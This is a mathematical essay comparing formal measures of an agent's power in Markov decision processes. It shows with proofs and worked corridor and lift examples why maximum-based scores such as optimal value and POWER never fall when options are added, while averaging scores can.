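# Why maximum-based power measures respect added options and averaging measures can violate this

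## What the scores measure and what it means to add an option

Economists, roboticists and AI researchers have proposed several formulas that score how much power, control or freedom an agent has in a given situation. The agent can be a person choosing from a menu, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The scores measure what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate one of these formulas with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without comparing possible lives with and without it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start instead from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

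A power measure reduces the many things an agent could do to one number. A *maximum-based score* depends on the best the agent could do with any of its available options. An *averaging score* takes a weighted mean over the agent's courses of action, with weights that sum to one. The two kinds of score can disagree when the agent gains one option and keeps all the old ones. Under conditions that can be stated exactly, a maximum-based score cannot fall when this happens. An averaging score can fall, sometimes just because the agent gained a branch that leads nowhere.

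### States, policies and options

These scores are usually defined on a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For example, a lift serving three floors is a small MDP whose states are the floors and whose actions are "up", "down" and "wait". Pressing "up" on the first floor leads to the second with probability 1, or 0.95 if the motor sometimes stalls.

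A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, such as "go up until the top floor, then wait". A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. For example, assigning 1 to the third floor and 0 to the others represents the goal of being at the top. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81.

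Turner and colleagues leave the reward function out of their basic model, because they want to describe what an agent could do before anyone says what it wants. Their tool for this is the *visit distribution*, which records how much discounted time a policy makes the agent spend in each state:

f(x) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state x at step t).

Suppose the agent in the lift example starts on the first floor at step 0, rides up one floor per step and then waits at the top. The visit distribution is 1 on the first floor, γ on the second and γ²/(1 − γ) on the third. With γ = 0.9, these values are 1, 0.9 and 8.1, which add up to 10. The total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy.

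Value then follows by multiplication. The value of a policy is Σₓ f(x)R(x), the discounted time in each state times the reward there, and the *optimal value* of a state is the largest such sum that any policy achieves from it:

V(s) = max over f in F(s) of Σₓ f(x)R(x).

For the agent that wants the top floor, the optimal value of the first floor is 8.1, which it gets by riding straight up.

The symbol F(s) in that formula is the *option set* of s, the set of all visit distributions the agent can bring about from s. Each member is an *option*. If two policies differ only in states the agent never reaches, they produce the same visit distribution and count as one option. This way of counting is fairly fine-grained. Riding to the top and waiting there is one option, and riding to the top and then shuttling between the second and third floors is another, although both take the agent to the same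 three floors. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a philosopher's critique of how others have used these results, gives a compact account of the same construction.

### Entropy and mutual information

Some of the scores come from information theory instead of reward. *Shannon entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

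Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

*Mutual information* measures how much one learns about one variable by observing another. Salge and colleagues write it as

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Suppose someone sets a light switch by tossing a fair coin. If the lamp always follows the switch, the mutual information between switch and lamp is 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, whichever way the switch points, the figure drops to about 0.53. If the lamp flickers on and off at random it is 0, although the lamp's own entropy is still a full bit. So entropy alone does not show that anyone is in control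 of anything. Empowerment, which Salge and colleagues define as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations, builds on mutual information for this reason.

### The inclusion requirement

Now take an environment and edit it. Let F(s) be the option set of state s before the edit and F′(s) the option set afterwards, and write score(s) and score′(s) for the numbers that some formula gives to s in the two versions. The *inclusion requirement* is the following demand:

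if F(s) ⊆ F′(s), then score(s) ≤ score′(s).

The old options must keep their old results. The notation ensures this by defining an option as the visit distribution it produces. Suppose builders add a door to a passage and leave the floor so slippery that the agent now falls one time in ten on its usual route. The old visit distribution is then missing from F′(s), so inclusion fails and the requirement does not apply. The discount rate, the rewards and any time horizon in the formula must also stay the same, because otherwise the score might change for reasons unrelated to options.

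Suppose a person is in a room with one door, and someone adds a second. The person can ignore the new door and still do everything they could do before, so a measure of their ability should not go down. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, prove something close to this for collective decision procedures in which no participant ever gains by misreporting their preferences. In such a procedure, a person's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing their report. If each possible outcome is the person's clear favourite under at least one admissible preference, then one procedure gives them results at least as good as another's in every case if and only if its menu for them always includes the other's.

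Economists stated the requirement for plain sets of alternatives long before anyone applied it to MDPs. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who rank the sets from which they will later choose, and used "preference for flexibility" to mean that a set is at least as good as each of its subsets. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, adopt the same condition for rankings of freedom and call it uncontroversial. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, applies it to MDPs as "menu monotonicity", which requires the value of choosing from a set of actions to be at least the value of choosing from any subset. He derives it from a broader requirement, that improving an action should never lower the value of the choice, by treating a missing action as one with a value of minus infinity.

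All of these are versions of the *weak form*, which requires that the score never fall when options are added. The *strict form* requires the score to rise whenever the option set grows. Pattanaik and Xu (2016), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, which first appeared in 1990, showed that a strict view can lead to ranking sets only by their size. They proposed three plausible-looking axioms for ranking sets by freedom, and the only ranking that satisfies them counts the alternatives. Under that ranking, a tenth brand of the same soap adds as much freedom as a first brand of bread.

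Puppe and Xu prefer a middle position, on which every set must contain at least one alternative whose removal would reduce freedom. They call such an alternative *essential*. On one reading, an alternative is essential if it is best under at least one preference a reasonable person might hold. Adding an option that is not best under any such preference would then neither increase nor reduce freedom. The strict form of the inclusion requirement is too strong for a score such as optimal value with a single fixed goal. Adding a door to a place the agent does not want to go does not change the best available result, so the score stays the same. Below, "the inclusion requirement" means the weak form unless otherwise stated.

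Whether even the weak form is reasonable depends on who chooses. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the economic literature, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) ask how an agent that prefers x to y should rank the set {x, y} against {x}. If a random device picks the outcome and might pick y, the larger set is worse for any agent that maximizes expected utility. If the agent picks, and cares only about what it ends up with, the two sets are equally good. If it also values having a choice, or suspects that its tastes may change before it picks, the larger set is better. The inclusion requirement therefore fits the cases where the agent picks. An averaging score treats the option set much as the random device does, so adding a worse option can lower the score.

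### Why the comparison uses one state

Applying the requirement to two different states, for example to say that a crossroads should score at least as high as a side street, requires relabeling states. Thorstad's rule is that s affords more options than s′ if F(s) ⊇ F(s′), but read literally, this condition never holds between two different states. Every option from s has the agent in s at step 0, and every option from s′ has it in s′, so the two sets have no member in common. (Turner and colleagues treat each visit distribution as a function of γ, which rules out accidental matches at one particular discount rate.) They therefore ask whether F(s) contains a *copy* of F(s′) after some pairs of states have swapped names. Thorstad's account makes the same extension.

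Relabelling weakens the comparison, because a reward function assigns rewards to particular states and may change when those states are swapped. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the state with more options has a lower optimal value than its rival under a reward function that gives reward only on the rival's side. Their theorem therefore covers only *most* ways of distributing the rewards over the states when it ranks states with more options as having more power, which is a weaker claim than the inclusion requirement. Adding an option to a single state requires no relabelling. The old options are all members of the new set, so the comparison can hold for every reward function.

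Delay causes a second difficulty. If the agent can get from s to s′, it can eventually do from s whatever it could do from s′, and one might expect s to score at least as high. But it gets there late. On the first floor of the building the agent is two steps from the top, and the optimal value is 8.1. On the second floor it is one step away and the optimal value is γ/(1 − γ) = 9. The first floor gives access to everything the second does and still has the lower value. In general, when one step leads from s to s′ with certainty, all that follows is

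V(s) ≥ R(s) + γV(s′),

and the right-hand side can be smaller than V(s′). This is no violation of the inclusion requirement, since the options of the second floor are not options of the first. They turn up there at best in a delayed form, with an extra step in front. A fixed horizon has a similar effect: within one step the agent on the second floor can reach the top and the agent on the first floor cannot.

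How much delay matters depends on γ. Turner and colleagues prove a bound for POWER, their rescaled average of optimal value over many reward functions. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and 0.01 when γ = 0.99. The bound requires travel in both directions, so it does not apply to a one-way passage.

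### The corridor example

One small environment is enough to compare all the scores. The agent starts in a state s, from which a corridor leads to a hub h. The hub opens onto eight rooms, r₁ to r₈, and the agent cannot leave a room once it enters. The edit adds a second exit from s to a new state d, which the agent also cannot leave. Every move always succeeds.

| State | Actions before the edit | Actions after the edit |
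|---|---|---|
| s | go to h | go to h; go to d |
| h | go to any one of r₁, …, r₈ | the same |
| r₁, …, r₈ | stay | the same |
| d | stay (out of reach from s) | stay (one step from s) |

Before the edit, the agent has eight options at s, one for each room. The option that ends in room rᵢ puts 1 on s, γ on h and γ²/(1 − γ) on rᵢ. The edit keeps these eight options and adds a ninth, which puts 1 on s and γ/(1 − γ) on d. So F(s) is a proper subset of F′(s), and the inclusion requirement applies to s. The options at h do not change. A *dead end* is any state that the agent cannot leave, so the eight rooms are dead ends too. Unlike the rooms, d is alone on its own branch and is one step closer to s.

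The state d is in the environment from the beginning, but no path from s leads to it until the option is added. Both versions of the environment therefore have the same states, and one reward function covers both.

The number of actions also differs from state to state. State s has one action before the edit and two after it, the hub has eight, and each room has one. Turner and colleagues instead give every state the same set of actions. This is harmless for their purposes because a maximum does not change when several actions do the same thing. In the corridor, their convention would give s eight actions, all leading to h, and the edit would redirect some of them to d. An agent that chooses actions at random would then end up in d with a probability between one in eight and seven in eight, depending on how many actions were redirected, even though the option set would contain the same nine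 options in every case.

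## Why a maximum cannot fall and an average can

Given a goal, every option has a value, so a state's option set becomes a list of numbers with one entry per option. If two options have the same value, that number appears twice. A score is a rule that turns a list of any length into a single number. Gaining an option adds an entry to the list, so the inclusion requirement means that an extra entry must never lower the result.

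### A maximum over a larger set

Write v(f) for the value of option f, and suppose the edit does not change the value of any old option. Then:

if F ⊆ F′, then max over f in F of v(f) ≤ max over f in F′ of v(f).

To prove this, let f* be an option with the highest value in F. Because F ⊆ F′, the agent still has f* after the edit, so the highest value in F′ is at least v(f*), the old maximum.

If the old maximum is M and the new option is worth y, the score stays at M when y ≤ M and otherwise rises by y − M. In the corridor example, if γ = 0.9 and the goal gives reward 1 in room r₃ and 0 everywhere else, the optimal value of s is 8.1 before the edit. It stays at 8.1 afterward because the new option, which ends in d, is worth 0. If the reward is in d instead, the eight old options are worth 0 and the new one is worth 9, so the optimal value rises from 0 to 9.

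The proof assumes that adding an option does not change the values of the old ones. It would fail for an agent that regrets the options it passes up, because each new option could make the old ones less satisfying. The proof also assumes that a best option exists. One always does in a finite MDP where each policy assigns a single action to each state, since there are only finitely many such policies. An infinite set with values 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on has no best option, but the same argument works for the least upper bound of the values.

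A partial converse also holds. For menus, Basteck and Lojkine prove that if the agent's best available result never gets worse under any preference, the menu has lost nothing. If the menu had lost an outcome z, an agent that preferred z to everything else would have a worse best result than before. In an MDP, this argument covers only the options that are strictly best for some reward function at some discount rate, which Turner and colleagues call non-dominated. Other options can disappear without lowering any optimal value. In the lift example, riding to the top and then shuttling between the second and third floors is such an option. Its visit distribution is a weighted average of those for waiting on the second floor, with weight γ/(1 + γ), and waiting on the third, with weight 1/(1 + γ). Shuttling can therefore never be worth more than the better of the two.

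### How an average falls

An *aggregation function* is a rule that combines several numbers into one. Marichal (2009) surveys these rules and sorts them by their properties in *Aggregation functions for decision making*. A rule is *idempotent* if it returns x whenever all its inputs are x. It is *strictly increasing* if the result goes up whenever at least one input goes up and none goes down. The arithmetic mean and every weighted mean with fixed positive weights have both properties.

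Any rule A with both properties violates the inclusion requirement. Start with an agent that has one option worth x, and add a second option worth y, where y is less than x. Then

A(x, y) < A(x, x) = x = A(x).

The inequality holds because raising y to x would raise the result, and the two equalities follow from idempotence. The agent's score has gone down even though it can still do everything it could do before.

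The argument also holds for unequal weights and for averages other than the arithmetic mean. If an option worth 1 joins an option worth 4, the arithmetic mean falls from 4 to 2.5, the geometric mean to 2 and the harmonic mean to 1.6.

The maximum is idempotent but not strictly increasing, since it stays the same when an option improves without overtaking the best one. It does have Marichal's weaker property, *unanimously increasing*, which means that the result rises when every entry rises. The maximum can be written as a weighted mean that puts weight 1 on the best option and 0 on the rest. An average can fall when an option is added because it puts some weight on options that the agent would not pick.

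When the old options differ in value, adding a worse one can raise the score under some idempotent and strictly increasing rules. One such rule sorts the values from lowest to highest and takes a weighted mean, with weights 0.5 and 0.5 for two options and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 for three. It gives options worth 0 and 1 a score of 0.5. Adding a third option worth −0.1 raises the score to 0.895, because the weight on the best option increases from 0.5 to 0.9.

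In 1930, Kolmogoroff and Nagumo independently used a condition that excludes such jumps. The condition, which Marichal calls *decomposability*, requires that replacing some of the entries by their own mean leave the overall mean unchanged. Suppose n options have a score of m and the agent gains an option worth y. By decomposability, the new score is the score of n options worth m and one worth y. By idempotence and strict increase, the score therefore falls if y < m, stays the same if y = m, and rises if y > m.

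Adding an option of value y to n options with arithmetic mean m changes the mean by (y − m)/(n + 1). In the corridor, with reward 1 in r₃ only, one of the eight old options is worth 8.1 and the other seven are worth 0, so their mean is 1.0125. Adding the option that ends in d, which is also worth 0, lowers the mean to 0.9. The mean would still fall if d carried enough reward to make this option worth 0.5, more than seven of the eight old options.

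### Averaging as an axiom

Decision theorists have made this behaviour an axiom for ranking sets. Gravel, Marchant and Sen (2016), in *Conditional Expected Utility Criteria for Decision Making under Ignorance or Objective Ambiguity*, study a person who knows which consequences an action might have, but not how likely they are. Each action is then a set of possible consequences. Their *Averaging* axiom applies to any two sets A and B with no member in common. It makes these three statements equivalent:

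- A is at least as good as B.
- A is at least as good as A ∪ B.
- A ∪ B is at least as good as B.

They compare this to school grades, where a new student raises the class average only by having a grade above it. Bolker and Jeffrey characterized closely related rankings in the 1960s, for sets with infinitely many members. Gravel and his co-authors work with finite sets. With two further axioms and an assumption that the supply of consequences is rich enough, they show that the person must rank sets by a weighted mean,

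Σ p(a)u(a) / Σ p(a), summed over the consequences a in the set,

where u(a) is the utility of a consequence and p(a) is a positive number for how plausible it is.

The averaging axiom conflicts with the inclusion requirement except in a trivial case. If A and B are disjoint and A is strictly better than B, the axiom makes A strictly better than A ∪ B. The inclusion requirement rules this out because A ∪ B contains everything in A. A ranking that satisfies both conditions can never place one of two disjoint sets strictly above the other, so it must treat any two single consequences as equally good.

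This is not an objection to the axiom in its own setting, where chance picks from the set, as in the random-device case from Barberà and colleagues. But people do not seem to follow the axiom even there. Vrijdags and Marchant tested the equal-weight version in *From Uniform Expected Utility to Uniform Rank-Dependent Utility* by asking people to choose between pairs of uncertain prospects with monetary gains, and found large-scale violations of Averaging.

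### The only rule that meets all three conditions

The maximum is the only rule that is idempotent (like a mean), respects inclusion and is *monotone*, which means that the score never falls when an option improves, though it may stay the same. A rule that takes any account of the weaker options must therefore lack at least one of these three properties.

Take any list of options, let M be the highest value in it, and suppose a rule has all three properties.

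First, the score is at most M. Raising every option to M cannot lower the score, because the rule is monotone, and the resulting score is M, because the rule is idempotent.

Second, the score is at least M. The best option alone scores M by idempotence, and by the inclusion requirement, adding the other options one at a time never lowers the score.

The score is therefore exactly M.

Both halves of this proof have counterparts in the literature on aggregation functions. Marichal notes that an increasing rule is idempotent if and only if its result always lies between the smallest and largest entry. *On generating of idempotent aggregation functions on finite lattices* (2018) contains the same equivalence for *lattices*, ordered systems in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The values can therefore be grades such as "poor", "fair" and "good" instead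 of numbers.

The second half shows that the rule is *disjunctive*, Marichal's word for a rule whose result is never below the largest entry. *Multivariate integration of functions depending explicitly on the minimum and the maximum* (2007) defines a measure of how close a disjunctive function is to being idempotent, and treats it as the function's closeness to the maximum. Such functions usually take a fixed number of entries, but the inclusion requirement also links lists of different lengths.

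All three conditions are necessary. The arithmetic mean is idempotent and monotone but does not respect inclusion. Twice the highest value minus the lowest is idempotent and respects inclusion, because a new option can only raise the highest value or lower the lowest. But it is not monotone. Options worth 1 and 0 score 2, and if the worse option improves to 0.5, the score drops to 1.5. For two options listed with the better one last, this function matches the one Ricci, quoted by Marichal, used to argue that idempotence (returning the common value when all entries are equal) is not enough to make a rule a mean.

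### Sums, counts and softened maxima

Many rules respect inclusion if they don't have to be idempotent. The number of options does, and so does the sum of their values as long as no value is negative. Neither rule is idempotent, since both give 2 rather than 1 for two options worth 1 each.

Marichal reports a theorem by Aczél that covers many rules of this kind. A rule is *associative* if one can score some of the options first, treat the result as a single option, and combine it with the rest without changing the final score. Under mild conditions on the range of values, every continuous, strictly increasing and associative rule for two entries has the form

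A(x, y) = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + φ(y))

for some continuous function φ that always rises or always falls. None of these rules is idempotent. If φ is increasing, adding an option worth y leaves the score at least as high exactly when φ(y) ≥ 0. For the ordinary sum, φ(y) is y itself, so an option with a negative value lowers the score. Whether a sum respects inclusion can thus depend on where someone puts the zero of the reward scale, although moving the zero does not change which option is best.

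Measures that give up idempotence count near-duplicates as additional options, as Pattanaik and Xu's ranking does with a tenth brand of soap. Basteck and Lojkine reduce the problem by counting two outcomes as one if the agent is indifferent between them under every preference it might have.

Kannai and Peleg, whose work Barberà and colleagues survey, showed that one cannot combine the attractions of sums and averages either. They considered two conditions on rankings of sets:

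- *Dominance* requires that adding an alternative worse than everything in a set makes the set worse, and that adding one better than everything in it makes the set better.
- *Independence* requires that if one set is strictly better than another, adding the same new alternative to both does not reverse the order.

Averages satisfy dominance but not independence. The mean of {10} is higher than that of {8, 9}, but adding an alternative worth 0 to both sets reverses the order, with means of 5 and about 5.67. Sums of positive values satisfy independence but not dominance, because even a poor alternative raises the sum. With six or more alternatives, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies both conditions. The maximum satisfies independence but fails dominance, because adding a worse alternative leaves it unchanged.

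Some rules lie between a maximum and an average. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, researchers often want a rule that favours the best action but still takes account of the others. Asadi and Littman (2016) compare several such rules in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. Most have a parameter β, the *inverse temperature*, which controls how strongly the best options dominate. The table shows what happens with β = 1 when an option worth 0 joins an option worth 1.

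| Rule | Formula for options worth x₁, …, xₙ | Before | After | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max xᵢ | 1 | 1 | none |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ xᵢ | 1 | 0.5 | respect for inclusion |
| Sum | Σ xᵢ | 1 | 1 | idempotence; also respect for inclusion if values can be negative |
| Count | n | 1 | 2 | idempotence |
| Log-sum-exp | (1/β) ln Σ e^(βxᵢ) | 1 | 1.313 | idempotence |
| Log-mean-exp ("mellowmax") | (1/β) ln((1/n) Σ e^(βxᵢ)) | 1 | 0.620 | respect for inclusion |
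| Boltzmann-weighted mean | Σ xᵢe^(βxᵢ) / Σ e^(βxᵢ) | 1 | 0.731 | respect for inclusion; monotonicity |

Log-sum-exp respects inclusion and log-mean-exp does not, although they differ only by the term ln(n)/β. In log-sum-exp, each new option adds a positive number to the sum, so the score always rises. Log-mean-exp, which Asadi and Littman propose under the name *mellowmax*, divides the sum by the number of options. This makes it idempotent, and it is also strictly increasing, so the proof above applies. Marichal lists the same formula as the exponential mean.

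As β grows, mellowmax approaches the maximum. When an option joins n others, mellowmax falls by less than ln(1 + 1/n)/β. With β = 10, the score in the table would fall only to about 0.931. The violation is small when β is large, but it can still occur at any finite β.

The Boltzmann-weighted mean is the average result of an agent that picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βx), a common model of choosers who make mistakes. It also approaches the maximum as β grows, but it is not monotone. With β = 1, if one option is worth 1 and the other improves from −5 to 0, the score drops from about 0.985 to 0.731, because the agent almost never picks the second option at −5 but picks it more than a quarter of the time at 0. The proof for strictly increasing rules therefore does not cover this mean, but a direct calculation shows when adding an option lowers the score. If the new option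 is worth y and the agent picks it with probability w, the old options keep their relative probabilities, so the score changes from m to (1 − w)m + wy, which is lower exactly when y < m.

These results also show the limits of Pitis's derivation of menu monotonicity, which treats adding an action as raising its value from minus infinity. This works for the maximum and log-sum-exp, because an option worth minus infinity leaves the score unchanged. It does not work for the arithmetic mean, because including such an option makes the score minus infinity, while leaving it out does not. For the Boltzmann-weighted mean, an option does drop out of the score as its value goes to minus infinity, but raising its value from there can lower the score.

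### Averaging over goals

POWER averages over reward functions, and it still counts as a maximum-based score, because the maximum over options comes first. Leaving aside the rescaling, and with a finite number of goals g, a score of this type has the form

score(s) = Σ w(g) · M(g), where M(g) = max over f in F(s) of v_g(f).

Here v_g(f) is the value of option f for goal g, and w(g) is that goal's weight. Suppose the weights are non-negative and the edit does not change them. By the lemma, no M(g) falls when the option set grows, so the weighted sum cannot fall either. It rises exactly when the new option has a higher value than every old one for at least one goal with positive weight.

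The order of the operations matters. Suppose two goals each have weight 0.5. Option a is worth 1 for the first goal and 0 for the second, option b is worth 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and option c is worth 0 for both.

| Options available | Best option for each goal, then average over goals | Average over goals for each option, then best option | Average over goals and options |
|---|---|---|---|
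| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a, b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The first column of scores describes an agent that learns its goal before it chooses, so a second specialized option is useful to it. The next column describes an agent that must choose before it knows the goal. Both scores respect inclusion because the agent takes the best option given what it knows. The last column averages over the options instead of taking the best one, so the useless option c lowers the score. Averaging over goals or chance events does not violate inclusion. If the lift sometimes stalls, each option's value is already an average over stalls, and adding another option does not change that value.

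The weights must be non-negative. If someone gives a negative weight to the goal of starting a fire, for instance, then a new way of starting one lowers the score. The weights must also stay the same when the option set grows. Write w′(g) and M′(g) for the weight of a goal and its best attainable value after the edit. The change in the score is then

Σ w(g)(M′(g) − M(g)) + Σ (w′(g) − w(g))M′(g).

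By the lemma, the first sum cannot be negative if the old weights are non-negative, but the second can be negative if weight moves from goals the agent can achieve well to goals it can achieve only poorly. Suppose all the weight is on a goal for which the agent's best option is worth 1. The agent gains an option worth 0.2 for a second goal, on which it previously scored 0, and someone then splits the weight equally between the two goals. The agent does as well as before on the first goal and better on the second, but its overall score falls from 1 to 0.6. A reward distribution that depends on which states exist can shift the weights this way. So can a rule that gives every state equal weight, because each new state takes weight from the old ones.

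## Optimal value and POWER

For a reward function r, the value of option f is f·r = Σₓ f(x)r(x), and the optimal value V(s) is the largest f·r over all f in F(s). With r and γ fixed, the value of an old option depends only on f, which does not change when other options are added. By the lemma about maxima, if F(s) ⊆ F′(s), then V(s) ≤ V′(s) for every reward function and every discount rate below 1.

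A new action at s cannot lower the optimal value of any other state either. Every old policy remains available, so no state loses an option, and states that lead to s gain some.

### From one goal to many

Optimal value measures how well the agent can do at a single goal. To cover a range of goals, in line with what philosophers call the dispositional view of power, Turner and colleagues put a probability distribution D on reward functions, with all rewards inside fixed bounds, and define the *average optimal value*

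V_D(s) = E[max over f in F(s) of f·r], with r drawn from D.

This quantity has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward at s itself, which the agent collects at step 0 whatever it does. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the total discounted time is 1/(1 − γ). POWER corrects both:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − r(s)].

Subtracting r(s) removes the visit at step 0. Any later return to s still counts, since the agent can choose whether to return. The remaining visits have a total discounted weight of 1/(1 − γ) − 1 = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor (1 − γ)/γ scales this total to 1. For the agent that rides the lift to the top with γ = 0.9, the subtraction changes the discounted visits from 1, 0.9 and 8.1 to 0, 0.9 and 8.1, and dividing by 9 gives 0, 0.1 and 0.9. POWER is the best weighted average of future rewards the agent can get, averaged over goals.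 If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

POWER changes continuously with γ, and its values at γ = 0 and γ = 1 are defined as limits. Only the next step matters at γ = 0, and only the long run matters at γ = 1. POWER cannot exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment, and it equals this bound if the agent can move to any state in one step with certainty and stay there.

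### Why POWER respects inclusion

Suppose F(s) ⊆ F′(s), and D and γ are the same before and after the edit. The argument for a weighted sum over goals then applies here too. For each reward function r, the lemma gives V(s) ≤ V′(s). The inequality still holds after we subtract r(s) from both sides and multiply by the positive factor (1 − γ)/γ. It therefore also holds for the expected values, which exist because the rewards are bounded.

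Therefore, POWER(s) ≤ POWER′(s) for every bounded distribution D and every γ between 0 and 1. The proof does not require rewards to be independent or similar across states.

Suppose every state in the corridor example has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. After the subtraction and rescaling, the option that ends in room rᵢ puts weight 1 − γ on the hub and γ on the room, while the option that ends in d puts all its weight on d. As γ approaches 1, the hub's weight goes to 0, so the agent picks the reachable end state with the highest reward. The expected maximum of n independent uniform draws is n/(n + 1), since n random points cut the interval into n + 1 gaps of equal expected length. In this limit, making d reachable raises POWER at s from 8/9 to 9/10.

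For smaller γ, POWER before the edit is (1 − γ)/2 + 8γ/9. To find the gain, let A be the rescaled value of the best old option. The reward in d exceeds A with probability 1 − A, and when it does, the average excess is (1 − A)/2. The expected gain is therefore E[(1 − A)²]/2, which cannot be negative.

| γ | POWER of s before | POWER of s after | Probability that d is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
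| close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.694 | 0.753 | 0.306 |
| 0.9 | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.150 |
| close to 1 | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.111 |

The state d has a POWER of 1/2, while the hub has 8/9. In Turner and colleagues' terminology, an action *seeks* more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much expected POWER, so going to the hub seeks more POWER than going to d. Adding d as an option still raises the POWER of s, because d is sometimes the best place to go. If s were scored by the mean POWER of the states it leads to, adding d would lower its score from 8/9 to about 0.69.

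Turner and colleagues work out POWER for three states of a small environment, also with independent uniform rewards. A terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbour and stay there has 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. In between is a state whose neighbour always sends the agent straight back. Its POWER is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

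or about 0.588 when γ = 0.9. An agent that prefers the neighbour can only be there every other step, so the second choice is worth less to it.

One can also get the three figures by editing a single state a twice, keeping every old option each time. At first the agent can only stay at a, and POWER is 1/2. Adding a move to a state b, from which the agent must return to a, raises POWER to 0.588. Letting the agent also stay at b raises it to 2/3.

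### When POWER rises strictly

Adding options changes POWER only if at least one of them is non-dominated, meaning that it is strictly best in the new set for some reward function at some discount rate. In that case, POWER rises for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, provided that D covers a wide enough range of goals.

Turner and colleagues state this proviso precisely. There must be two numbers b < c such that D gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every reward function whose values lie between b and c. Independent draws from a single continuous distribution satisfy this. A distribution that places reward only on r₃ does not, and under it the dead end d adds nothing.

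The average maximum rises strictly when a new option is strictly best for some reward function. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which option is best, because all options have the same total discounted time. One can therefore scale and shift the rewards until they lie between b and c. The new option stays strictly best under any sufficiently small change to these rewards, so it is strictly best on a whole region of reward functions, to which D gives positive probability. Adding the option raises the maximum throughout that region and does not lower it for any other reward function, so the average rises. An option that is non-dominated at one discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 is non-dominated at all such rates, so the result does not depend on which of them the agent uses.

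Adding many options can leave POWER unchanged. Suppose we add doors between all eight rooms in the corridor example, so that an agent starting from s can move among the rooms in any order. Every new option passes through the hub and divides the remaining time among the rooms. Its value is a weighted average of the values of staying in one room, so it cannot exceed the best of them. The POWER of s therefore stays the same under every reward distribution. The POWER of r₁, where the agent previously had no choice, rises from 1/2 to 8/9 with independent uniform rewards.

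Closing the doors again would remove options from s without reducing its POWER, because all the non-dominated options would remain. For every reward function, at least one of the best options is non-dominated. If several options tie for best, almost any tiny change to the rewards makes one of them the only best option, so that option is non-dominated.

At γ = 1 the rise can vanish even when the new options are non-dominated. Suppose the edit adds a second passage from s, through a state k, to the same eight rooms. The agent can now choose the more rewarding of h and k on its way. With independent uniform rewards, POWER rises by

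(1 − γ)(2/3 − 1/2) = (1 − γ)/6,

which is about 0.017 when γ = 0.9 and shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. In the limit, only the states where the agent spends its time in the long run affect POWER, and a second route to the same rooms does not add any.

### When one state has a copy of another's options

For two different states, Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.6 gives a weaker result than the inclusion proof. If F(s) contains a relabelled copy of every non-dominated option in F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for *most* distributions.

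"Most" refers to a count of distributions within an orbit. The *orbit* of a distribution D is the set of all distributions obtained by rearranging which states get which rewards. By the proposition, every orbit contains at least as many distributions that give s strictly more POWER than s′ as distributions that give s′ strictly more than s.

An environment with three states, a, b and d, illustrates the difference. At a, the agent can stay or move to b and stay there. At d, it can only stay. Swapping the names a and d turns staying at d into staying at a, which is one of the two options there. The agent may have one of three goals, each of which gives reward 1 to a different state and 0 to the others.

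| Rewarded state | POWER of a | POWER of d | POWER of a without the move to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 |

State a has more POWER than d for two of the three goals and less for the third, but adding the move to b does not lower a's POWER for any of them.

The proof of the proposition pairs up distributions. If s′ has more POWER than s under D, then swapping the names in D gives a distribution under which s has more than s′. The swap sends different distributions to different distributions, so those that favour s′ cannot outnumber those that favour s. One lemma in the proof compares the expected maximum over a set of options under D with the expected maximum, under the relabelled D, over a second set that contains a copy of the first. If no names change, the lemma covers the case where the second set contains the first set itself.

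If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, rearranging the rewards among states leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so a result that holds for most of the orbit must hold for that distribution. For other distributions, Turner and colleagues point out that the count treats all rearrangements equally, although some may be much more likely than others to describe a real agent's goals. They also note that the proposition compares only two states at a time. The distributions that give x less POWER than y may differ from those that give y less than z, so the full ranking of the three states need not hold for most distributions.

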